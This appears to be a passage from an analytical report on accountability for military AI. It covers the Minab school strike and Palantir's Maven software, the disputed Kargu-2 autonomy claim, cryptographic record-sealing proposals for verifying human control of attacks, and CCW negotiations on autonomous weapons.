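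After the Minab strike, a Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with its contracts said the government has primary responsibility for data quality. If military staff expect the software to flag old intelligence, and Palantir expects the staff to do it, old intelligence may go unchecked.

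### How independent are these reviewers?

An independent observer needs a separate chain of command, access to the data and the power to delay or stop an attack. The reviewers who know most about a particular strike generally work for the command that carries it out. The clearest power to refuse belongs to reviewers who approve types of weapon and never see the target.

| Reviewer | Separate chain of command? | Access to the data? | Power to delay or stop? |
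|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers who review new weapons | Outside the strike team, but usually in the same ministry or armed force | Design and test results, nothing on later attacks | Over the weapon, if national rules make their findings binding |
| Senior officials under Directive 3000.09 | Above the strike team, in the same department | Advice from lawyers and testers | Over the weapon, unless the Deputy Secretary waives the review |
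| Operational testers | Separate from the strike team, in the same department | The best view of how the software behaves | No, though bad results may delay the weapon |
| Legal advisers | Usually serve the commander they advise | The target file and the harm estimate | Advice only, which a commander may treat as a refusal |
| Civilian-harm teams | Mostly work for the command | Maps, imagery and patterns of civilian life | Advice only, and a command can leave them out |
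| Staff watching live video | Usually part of the operation | What the camera shows while the link works | Only if the decision-maker hears them in time and can still call off the weapon |
| Battle damage analysts | Partly: the Defense Intelligence Agency usually does the third phase | Imagery and intelligence after the attack | No |
| Civilian casualty assessors | Usually the same command | Strike records and outside reports, if the command collects them | No, but they may help prevent a repeat |
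| Inspector general | Separate from the commands, but open to dismissal | What officials agree to show | Recommendations only |
| Suppliers' cleared staff | Yes, but the military is their employer's customer | Use of the software, not necessarily the intelligence | Perhaps over access to the software, not over a strike |

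## Why did no check stop the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Staff at US Central Command had used decision-support software to prepare their list of targets, so the strike shows how checks can fail when a military uses such software. It is not evidence of how an autonomous weapon behaves, because people ordered it.

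As of mid-October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. Most of what is known about it comes from anonymous officials who spoke to CNN and Bloomberg News. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's investigation, and other articles, such as one in the Hindustan Times, mostly summarise its findings and do not independently confirm them. The physical facts about the school are better established.

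### The attack and the death toll

The missiles struck between 10.30 and 11.30 on a Saturday morning, during school hours in Iran. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), a fact-finding mission appointed by the United Nations Human Rights Council found that the first missile hit the school's lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the neighbouring naval base. The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader.

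Middle East Eye reported that Iran's foreign ministry called the attack a "double-tap", which usually means a second strike timed to hit survivors or rescuers. In an interview published as WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), Jeremy Scahill of the investigative outlet Drop Site News said witnesses described the strikes as coming in quick succession. The interval between the missiles does not prove that the second was timed to hit survivors or rescuers, because planners can assign two missiles to one building from the start.

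Counts of the dead differ slightly. Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists these victims as 73 boys and 47 girls from the school, 26 female teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site also reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Its figures match the prosecutor's so closely that the two counts may not be independent. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites unnamed independent investigators who counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Bloomberg also reports that at least 123 children died.

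Other Iranian figures are higher. State media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed, and the foreign ministry also reported 168 children killed. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites Iranian officials who said more than 175 children and teachers had died. The prosecutor's lower total is more credible because he broke it down by category and an official of a country at war has little reason to understate its losses.

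### A record that nobody corrected

The school stood on land that had been part of the military compound, but public evidence showed that its use had changed. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, assembly rows and play markings on the ground. The school also had its own website.

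According to Bloomberg's sources, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. When planners drew up targets for the war in February 2026, the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

The planners may also have had more recent bad information. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the UN mission concluded that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the planners needed to check both what the building was and who was inside. The claim about the commander should have given someone a reason to look at the site again.

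### What Maven did, and what staff expected of it

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs into a single picture for commanders and their staff. They use the system to view and coordinate operations, from choosing targets to directing forces. When they prepare a strike, it comes after the initial intelligence and before the later reviews.

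Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Central Command particularly wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's navy, so the site seemed to fit the plan. In past wars, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon inquiry said Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

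The lost hours might not have prevented the strike, because part of the work was judging how well each target suited the operation's aims. An officer could have spent an afternoon comparing a "Revolutionary Guard" record with an order to cripple the Guard's navy and still approved the target. The extra time would have helped only if the officer had used it to look at a recent image or question the record.

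Officials involved in the inquiry said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials thought these staff relied too much on its AI. It's not clear why the staff expected such warnings, but relying on them instead of checking the record is a form of automation bias. If the 2019 note never reached Maven, the software could not have compared it with the target record, though it could in principle have warned that the record was old.

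Palantir denied responsibility for the data and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it.

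### Warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's sources told Cohen about a different failure, in which senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

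Both accounts can be true, since some staff may have waited for a warning from Maven while their superiors disregarded warnings from elsewhere. These failures would need different remedies. A better alert in Maven would help an analyst who did not know that a record was old, but it would not prevent a strike if a commander knew this and approved the target anyway.

The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry said this demand left less time to finalise targets. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, and the officials attributed this to both staff cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would have raised concerns.

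### What it would have taken to catch the mistake

The times in this table are rough estimates for one site, and assume an observer with the necessary clearance and access.

| Missed chance | What the observer would have needed to see | Time | Evidence for the missed chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls and a playground, visible by 2018 | A recent satellite image beside the older one | 15 minutes | Public satellite images |
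| The analyst's note of 2019 | Notes on the site from both intelligence systems | A few minutes, if one search covered both | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |
| Entry into Maven | The date of the classification, and a list of what Maven does not check | A few minutes | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |
| Database warnings | The warning, then a recent image | Less than a minute to read, 15 minutes to follow up | Anonymous sources, through CNN |
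| No civilian-harm review | A map of civilian buildings, and the school's website | About an hour | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |
| Approval in the rush of the first day | A list of targets that nobody had recently checked | An hour to read it, perhaps a day's delay for doubtful sites | Anonymous officials, through Bloomberg |

Checking one site would have been quick, but the target list was long. Comparing images for 1,000 targets at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which 25 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. That seems manageable for a force preparing a major war. Spending an hour reviewing each target for civilian harm would take ten people ten days at the same hours, or 100 days for the one person left on Central Command's team.

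Even a full team might therefore have had to choose which targets to review. It could have started with buildings that were in or near towns and had records that were years old, which would have included the school. Because the building's location was fixed, staff could also have checked it years before the final days of February, even if intelligence about a commander's whereabouts would have left less time later.

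An observer would also have needed the power to block a strike on a target. The analyst in 2019 saw the right evidence, but a note in a separate database could not stop a strike seven years later.

### Why a collateral damage estimate would not have helped

A collateral damage estimate assumes that the target has been identified correctly, so an analyst who believed the school was a Revolutionary Guard building would have counted the children inside as military personnel. The analyst would probably have counted no civilians in the neighbouring buildings on the base either. An analyst could have followed every step correctly and estimated no civilian casualties, so the strike could have passed even with a cutoff value of zero. The actual estimate is not public.

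The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact" and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on something else, so more accurate missiles would not have helped.

The method could have worked if the record had correctly identified the school beside the naval base before analysts started calculating. They could then have recommended attacking the base at night, with an aimpoint and weapon chosen to spare the school.

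### What the American government has said

The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by September 2026. In March, President Trump suggested that Iran might have carried out the attack, saying that "other nations have Tomahawks", as The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports. Shalev points out that the United States was the only country firing Tomahawks in the war. On 24 June, Trump said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but suggested without evidence that imagery of missile fragments might be "AI generated".

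According to Shalev, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. He also testified that month that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Such a location could explain why planners were interested in the area, but being near missiles does not make a school a lawful target. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes.

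A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not target civilians". This is compatible with the evidence of a mistaken identification, but it leaves open whether commanders did enough to avoid one.

### An inquiry held by the command under investigation

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources. CNN's sources said that the first two phases of battle damage assessment pointed to the same conclusion within a week. The Pentagon then appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate Central Command, but lawmakers say Central Command has held his initial report since he submitted it in April.

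One of Cohen's sources said that Central Command "locked down" the investigation, and only a handful of officers could see what the people involved in the strike had said in interviews. This restriction may have delayed learning from the strike, because officers planning further attacks on Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

A US official gave CNN a more favourable explanation. The official said the inquiry was meant to replace the third phase of damage assessment, which the Pentagon had not ordered, and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed a body unconnected to the strike. The official also said the report took longer because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible error. The history of the site makes that plausible, but Bloomberg's sources said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for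 several months.

In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* attributes this to anonymous sources and reports that the timing was not final. Publicly, the Pentagon said that the investigation was ongoing and that it had no updates.

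Members of Congress have tried to force the report's release. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days do not start while the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

### What "beyond negligence" means

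The UN mission published its findings on 17 September 2026. It interviewed 73 people for the report, which also covers other events in Iran, and studied satellite images, videos and munitions. The mission also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity in the report, so it is unlikely to be biased toward Tehran.

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) says the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable". It also concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence".

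The mission found that the strike was reckless, meaning that the United States knew about a substantial risk and went ahead anyway. It said that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Negligence would have meant failing to notice a risk that a competent attacker would have noticed. The mission did not find that the United States planned to kill schoolchildren.

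It leaves open which individuals knew enough to be reckless. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 did not approve the strike, and an officer who approved it may never have seen the note. Their combined knowledge doesn't make either of them reckless. CNN's report about the bypassed warnings supports the mission's conclusion more strongly, because it says that commanders who approved targets knew the intelligence was outdated.

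Those commanders might reply that they could not tell from a general warning about old intelligence that this building was a school. They may also have thought the risk at any single site was small. This defence is weaker for a long list of targets. If 1% of 1,000 records were wrong, forces would attack about ten wrong sites. A commander who ignored the warnings to move faster would accept that risk for the whole list, even without knowing which buildings were affected.

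The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Shalev reports that the investigators wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. To establish whether a particular commander was reckless, a court would need the database warnings, the target file and the interviews in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

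## What can outside investigators establish after an attack?

The UN mission on Iran had none of these records when it reported on the Minab school, so it had to rely on evidence from outside the American military. Most outside investigators work this way. They can often establish what an attack did, but find it much harder to learn what the attacker knew or whether a person chose the target.

### Who investigates, and how

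The UN Human Rights Council appoints fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry to investigate violations. The Security Council's panels of experts monitor arms embargoes and other sanctions. Both kinds of body can ask a government for documents but cannot search a headquarters. Human rights groups such as Amnesty International interview survivors and visit sites when they can get in. Airwars works mostly from a distance, gathering local reports and the names and photographs of the dead.

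The Red Cross normally raises its concerns with an armed force in private, which helps it get access. The force may change its conduct as a result, but outsiders rarely learn what the Red Cross found. Journalists sometimes speak to the attacker's own officers and learn about their orders, as they did in Gaza.

Fragments are often enough to identify a weapon. After an explosion killed cadets at the Tripoli Military Academy on 4 January 2020, a technical committee from Libya's defence ministry collected metal fragments and identified them as parts of a Blue Arrow 7, a Chinese laser-guided missile. It concluded that a drone had attacked the site. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) printed the committee's report in an annex. The committee was not neutral, since it worked for the government whose academy the missile had hit, but another specialist could check its identification against the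 fragments.

Investigators date damage by comparing satellite images from before and after an attack. They locate a video by matching its buildings and roads to a map, and can estimate the time from the shadows. Witnesses may know whether fighters were using a building, though some are mistaken or afraid to talk. Hospital and burial records supply names, dates and injuries, but leave out people still under the rubble.

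Patient investigators can reconstruct a great deal without the cooperation of the people they investigate. The Panel identified at least 505 Russian military cargo flights from Syria to Libya in 2020. It had recordings of crews talking to Cypriot air traffic control, and noted that they often asked for a lower altitude because they were flying "heavy". In another case, it found cargo manifests suspicious partly because none had a name, signature or stamp.

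### Counting the dead

Outside and official counts of the dead at Minab are fairly close. Independent investigators put the number at 157. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) gives the Iranian authorities' figure as 168, which is 7 per cent higher, and says that more than 110 were children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead (168 children and 14 adults), 16 per cent above the investigators' count. The figure 168 is therefore the total in one Iranian account and the number of children in the other. The Pentagon has published no count of its own.

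A list of names is the best way to settle such differences, but lists can be incomplete. The day after the Tripoli attack, the Libyan health ministry reported 30 dead and 33 wounded. The defence ministry's report in March said the attack had killed 32 students, but its list of dead students has only 26 entries. Later deaths in hospital might explain the rise from 30 to 32, but they would not explain why the list is shorter.

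An attacker's count of civilian deaths can be too low even if nobody is lying. A military may accept a reported death only when it can match the report to its own strike log, and it will miss deaths that nobody reports to it. Outside counts can be too high, because relatives and armed groups do not always say who was a fighter.

### Which questions outsiders can answer

| Question | How well outsiders can answer it | Main evidence | What can mislead them |
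|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attack hit? | Usually well | Satellite images and located videos | Several attacks on the same place |
| Who died? | Often well, given time | Names, relatives, hospital and burial records | Missing bodies, or fighters listed as civilians |
| Which weapon was it? | Often well | Fragments and the pattern of damage | Several forces own the same model |
| Was the target military? | Sometimes | Earlier images, witnesses, signs of military use | Secret or very brief military use |
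| What did the attacker know? | Partly | Publicly visible facts, leaks | Intelligence that outsiders have never seen |
| How many civilian deaths did the attacker accept? | Rarely | Leaked orders and estimates | Treating the actual toll as the forecast |
| Did a person choose the target? | Very rarely | Recovered software, missing radio equipment | Treating what a weapon can do as what it did |

The last three questions are about decisions inside the attacking force. A playground in a satellite image shows what the attacker could have known, and an investigator may reasonably conclude that the attacker should have known it. But the investigator needs the target file to establish what was in it. Similarly, if a strike kills 12 civilians, the attacker may have predicted none or 20. The investigator can establish the prediction only from the collateral damage estimate and the approval, or from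 an officer who saw them.

Identifying the weapon also does not show who used it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a framework for cyber operations carried out by AI, which distinguishes the state whose system acted, whoever deployed it and whoever commanded the deployment. Proof of one party's role does not prove another's. Similarly, Turkish military advisers were in Libya when Turkish drones were used there, so a drone fragment does not show whether a Libyan or a Turkish officer gave the order.

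Even access to a weapon's software may not be enough to establish what happened in an attack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a research agenda for investigating AI systems after an incident, warns that investigators may be unable to reproduce a system's behaviour even when they have preserved the available evidence. It adds that investigators without full access often depend on voluntary cooperation from the company that holds the durable records. After an attack, the armed force under suspicion usually holds those records.

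### What the UN panel wrote about the Kargu-2

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon hunted people comes from two paragraphs of the Panel's 548-page report on Libya. On 27 March 2020, the prime minister of the Government of National Accord announced an offensive against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The Panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems", of which it gave the Kargu-2 as an example, then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops, as did other loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

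The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives onto its target. An operator can steer it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. The Panel's account made news around the world in late May 2021. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reported that it was unclear whether the attack had killed any soldiers, though the UN experts implied that it probably had. Researcher Zachary Kallenborn said such an event would be "a new chapter in autonomous weapons".

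The Panel's wording supports much less than that. It lists several types of weapon joined by "or" and does not specify which of them attacked which convoy. "Remotely engaged" would also be an odd description of an attack that nobody controlled. "Without requiring data connectivity" describes what the weapon could do, and it may still have had a data connection during the attack.

The report does not clearly say that a Kargu-2 killed anyone, either. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the Red Cross's website, reprints an article by James Vincent of The Verge. Vincent was more careful than most, but he too took the Panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones and autonomous weapons. In the Panel's report, the sentence with that phrase begins with "These" and follows a reference to Pantsir S-1 air defence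 systems. It then describes the use of these systems in a mode meant to avoid jamming, so the "casualties" appear to be air defence vehicles.

The Panel doesn't date any Kargu-2 attack. Many accounts place one in March 2020 because the offensive began then, but the Panel's table of embargo violations lists the drone's transfer to Libya under 27 May. In a footnote early in its account of the fighting, the Panel lists its sources as confidential military contacts, UN reporting, papers by outside analysts, its own analysis and social media commentary. Its paragraph on the Kargu-2 mentions no flight log, recovered software or operator's testimony.

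The Panel had little reason to look for them. Its job was to monitor an arms embargo, and delivering a Kargu-2 broke the embargo whether or not a person later steered it. This may be why the report covers who supplied weapons in detail but only briefly describes how one of them selected its targets.

Specialists disagreed about how much the passage implied. In Vincent's article, Kallenborn said it "heavily implies" that the drone used machine learning to find its targets. Jack McDonald, of King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to one system. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published at West Point, also found no definite statement that such systems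 had killed people.

The manufacturer's statements do not settle the matter, because a company has reason to exaggerate a product's abilities in advertising and to understate them when the United Nations is asking questions. STM had advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. After the report came out, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

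On 24 August 2026, Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relayed the New York Times's findings on the attack in Zaporizhzhia. The United Nations and the Red Cross jointly appealed for rules on autonomous weapons the next day. ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) reports that they still had not confirmed any battlefield use of these weapons.

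### Why remote and autonomous attacks look the same

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told Vincent. Suppose two of these drones dive onto two lorries, one selected by an operator who saw it on a screen and the other matched by software to a stored profile. Witnesses would describe the same dive, and investigators would find the same motors, camera and explosive.

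Intercepted radio signals might not help investigators much in working out whether a person chose the target. An autonomous drone can send video to an operator who does nothing with it, so a video signal doesn't prove human control. If the drone loses its link after an operator has chosen the target, it can finish the attack by itself, so radio silence in the last seconds doesn't prove that the drone made the choice. Software that survives in the wreckage may show that the drone had an autonomous mode, but investigators would still need a log to know whether someone had switched it on.

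Evidence that an attack was autonomous is stronger when the drone had no means of receiving orders. The drones that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, but the Panel never reported that the Kargu-2 lacked one. An armed force that wanted to hide autonomous attacks could fit an antenna to every drone.

### Sealing the record of an order

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way to provide the missing evidence. They start from a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming projectiles, but still allow remotely controlled ones. They thought inspectors could hardly ever show that a weapon had no hidden autonomous mode, since converting it might only take a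 software switch. Inspectors would instead check after an attack whether a person had ordered it.

The method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. It works like a fingerprint:

fingerprint at the time = hash(original record)

The record is authentic if hash(record handed over later) gives the same fingerprint. The procedure has six steps:

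1. The operator's console records the video and other data on the screen, the commands it receives, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records identity codes for the operator and the responsible commander, which they might carry in physical keys.
2. The state keeps the part of this record from just before the operator selects the target until the order to attack.
3. The console's computer calculates the fingerprint. A device called a "glass box", whose design is public, stores it with the time of the order.
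4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends the fingerprint and time to a second glass box on the weapon. The weapon's box also records when the weapon fired and a fingerprint of the weapon's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, collect the fingerprints and check that the boxes work.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks for the record, calculates its fingerprint again and compares the two.

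An order recorded on a console at 14:03:07 could have caused a shot fired at 14:03:09, but not one fired at 14:03:05, even if the record is genuine. Comparing the times this way requires the console's and weapon's clocks to agree to within a fraction of a second.

Altmann (2024) added in *Verification Is Possible* that inspectors could choose attacks at random as well as on suspicion. Random checks can be effective even if inspectors open only a small share of the records. In a hypothetical case, a state makes 1,000 attacks and falsifies the records of 20. Inspectors who can recognise a false record would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one if they opened 10 records at random, and about an 88 per cent chance if they opened 100.

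### What a matching fingerprint proves

A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the computer calculated the fingerprint. Together with the two time stamps, it is good evidence that an order came from a particular console before the weapon fired. If the weapon's glass box holds the console's fingerprint, the weapon and the console were also in contact around the time of the attack.

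A matching fingerprint does not prove who gave the order. Gubrud and Altmann admit that this is difficult to prove, and an operator could lend a colleague the key. The match also does not prove that the record was true, because a computer can calculate a valid fingerprint for a staged video.

The record might show how long the operator looked at the target, but not whether the operator understood it. If the officer in Gaza who spent 20 seconds on each target had worked at such a console, the video would have shown a person making a choice. Gubrud and Altmann would not have accepted that as control, because they wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on software to recognise it. Any unit working from automatically generated target lists would probably fail that standard. An investigator could use the sealed video to argue that human control had been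 inadequate, which no outsider can do now.

The scheme also does little to show that the records are complete, because an attack that nobody recorded has no fingerprint. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) offers a partial solution from another field. Whenever an owner moves or repairs a warhead, it seals a record and immediately gives the other party the fingerprint. Each record also contains the previous record's fingerprint, and the parties can ask each other to reveal these links at agreed intervals. Removing a record from the middle would break the chain. The same method would expose the deletion of a drone attack from a log, but not an attack that was never recorded.

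If outside investigators such as Airwars or a UN panel documented a drone strike at a certain place and time, inspectors could look for a matching fingerprint. A missing fingerprint would not prove that the weapon was autonomous, since the recorder might have failed, but the state would have to explain why it was missing.

### Secrecy, lost weapons and changed software

Armed forces will not want an enemy to see what their operators saw. Altmann therefore proposes that the state keep the video and hand it over later, perhaps months after the attack but probably not much more than a year. Gubrud and Altmann would also let the state reveal only selected details. They say that anyone who stole the organisation's database would get only "strings of gibberish". That is true of the fingerprints, but the time stamps next to them would show when each console had ordered attacks, so the organisation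 would still have to protect the time stamps.

Many of these weapons destroy themselves when they hit, so Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before impact. The station would store the record and calculate both fingerprints. This works only if the weapon has a communication link. A drone without one would leave its launch settings but no record of the object its software selected. Under a ban on autonomous attacks, the missing record would itself be suspicious. If a treaty allowed some autonomous attacks, however, investigators would often have only the launch settings to examine.

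A state could show inspectors one version of a weapon's software and load another the next day. Altmann accepts this, so he relies on checks after the attack. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, calls for registering each autonomous system with the exact version of its AI model and tying the legal review to that version. It also describes a chip in a drone that applies legal rules before each manoeuvre and sends back its records when the drone reconnects. A loitering munition that explodes could not send back records this way, and the proposal leaves lethal weapons to a later paper.

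Whether investigators can trust a log also depends on who controls the recorder. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an operator's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a separate hardware component to AI systems to confirm what kind of machine wrote the log. But a weapon's manufacturer may depend on the defence ministry that wants to hide something. The glass box is meant to avoid this problem through an open design and inspections.

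*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that tamper-resistant hardware attached to AI chips might be adapted to verify how drones make decisions. The major limitation of this approach is that a state could switch off the verification at any moment and break its commitments. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind.

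None of these proposals gives inspectors instruments comparable to those they have for nuclear weapons. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish types of missile by measuring neutrons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and that methods for examining the inside of a neural network are too immature to persuade all experts. Sealed records avoid part of this difficulty because they document an attack, so nobody has to predict what the software will do. But they are still only a design, and Altmann says that researchers still need to build and test the glass boxes, work out rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and study systematically how a state might cheat.

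In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann answer doubts about verification by combining the records with inspections of factories, test sites and bases, and with each state's own intelligence. Their 2013 paper assumed that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need large test programmes that are hard to hide. That assumption seems less safe now that cheap drones carry commercial minicomputers. Altmann has since suggested signs that might prompt an inquiry, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a force could plausibly have operators for.

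### Would states open their records?

Altmann thinks the technical obstacles and the cost are small, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks routinely. He considers political will the main problem, and the history of arms control supports this view. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. States may also leave strong inspection powers unused. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a source from 2021, notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows one state to demand an inspection of another, but no such inspection has taken place.

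heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that a 2026 conference on military AI recommended that armed forces document their decisions when they use automated weapons, so that others can establish responsibility later. This would create records but give outsiders no way to check them. Even a general requirement for effects to be "traceable and explainable" has been contentious. Human Rights Watch objected in January 2026 that a draft had dropped it (*Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems*).

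A state could also seal its records without waiting for a treaty. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a UNIDIR report, proposes a way to verify commitments that states make outside treaties, such as a moratorium on nuclear tests. Altmann similarly suggests that, for drones, a trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints and confirm on request that a recording is authentic. States would have some reason to take part, because they could refute false accusations. If the force that used the Kargu-2 in Libya had sealed its recordings in 2020, it could have shown whether an operator chose each target, and nobody would have had to rely on a disputed paragraph and the manufacturer's denial.

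## What have governments agreed, and what do they still dispute?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so no state has to seal its records of an attack or show them to inspectors. In September 2026, the expert group adopted a set of elements for a future instrument, and in November the CCW's parties gave the group two years to develop it. Neither decision creates new legal duties for anyone who uses these weapons.

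### How the CCW works

The CCW is a framework treaty whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, including those on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state has to follow only the protocols it has accepted. Most supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want them in a new protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party formally objects. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says this gives every state an "effective veto". States rarely have to use it openly, because if a delegation makes clear that it cannot accept a sentence, the chair has to change or drop the sentence or risk losing the whole text.

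At the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, most parties wanted to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The conference instead gave the expert group ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), the parties asked the group in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This phrase let states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one work on the same text. The work took 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

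### What the expert group adopted

UNODA (2026) lists the group's final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch summarised it for the Review Conference's preparatory committee a week after its adoption, and delegations then said what they thought was missing. The table draws on their statements in the UN transcript.

| Subject | What the elements include | What the group left out |
|---|---|---|
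| The weapons | A working description based on what a system can do | Proposals to narrow it by the system's design purpose or main function |
| Prohibitions | Bans that follow from existing law | A ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit |
| Control | Control and human judgement, which people exercise directly or indirectly | A person's authorisation of material changes to the mission |
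| Risk | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects, and states should reduce bias | Reliability, predictability and traceability, and new legal reviews after a modification |
| Accountability | Responsibility stays with people and states | Details of how to apply this in practice |

Austria complained that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. In den Bosch had publicly explained one deletion on 3 September, that of a paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, some delegations rejected the word "shall" in the paragraph because it sounded like a treaty. In den Bosch thought "should" would weaken states' existing duties, so he removed the paragraph and left the matter to future negotiations.

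Deleting the ban on unpredictable weapons may matter more. The December 2025 draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Brazil argues that this ban already follows from existing law. If so, deleting it has not made any attack lawful. But lawyers reviewing a new weapon now have no agreed wording to test it against. They must argue from general principles, and lawyers in different countries may reach different results.

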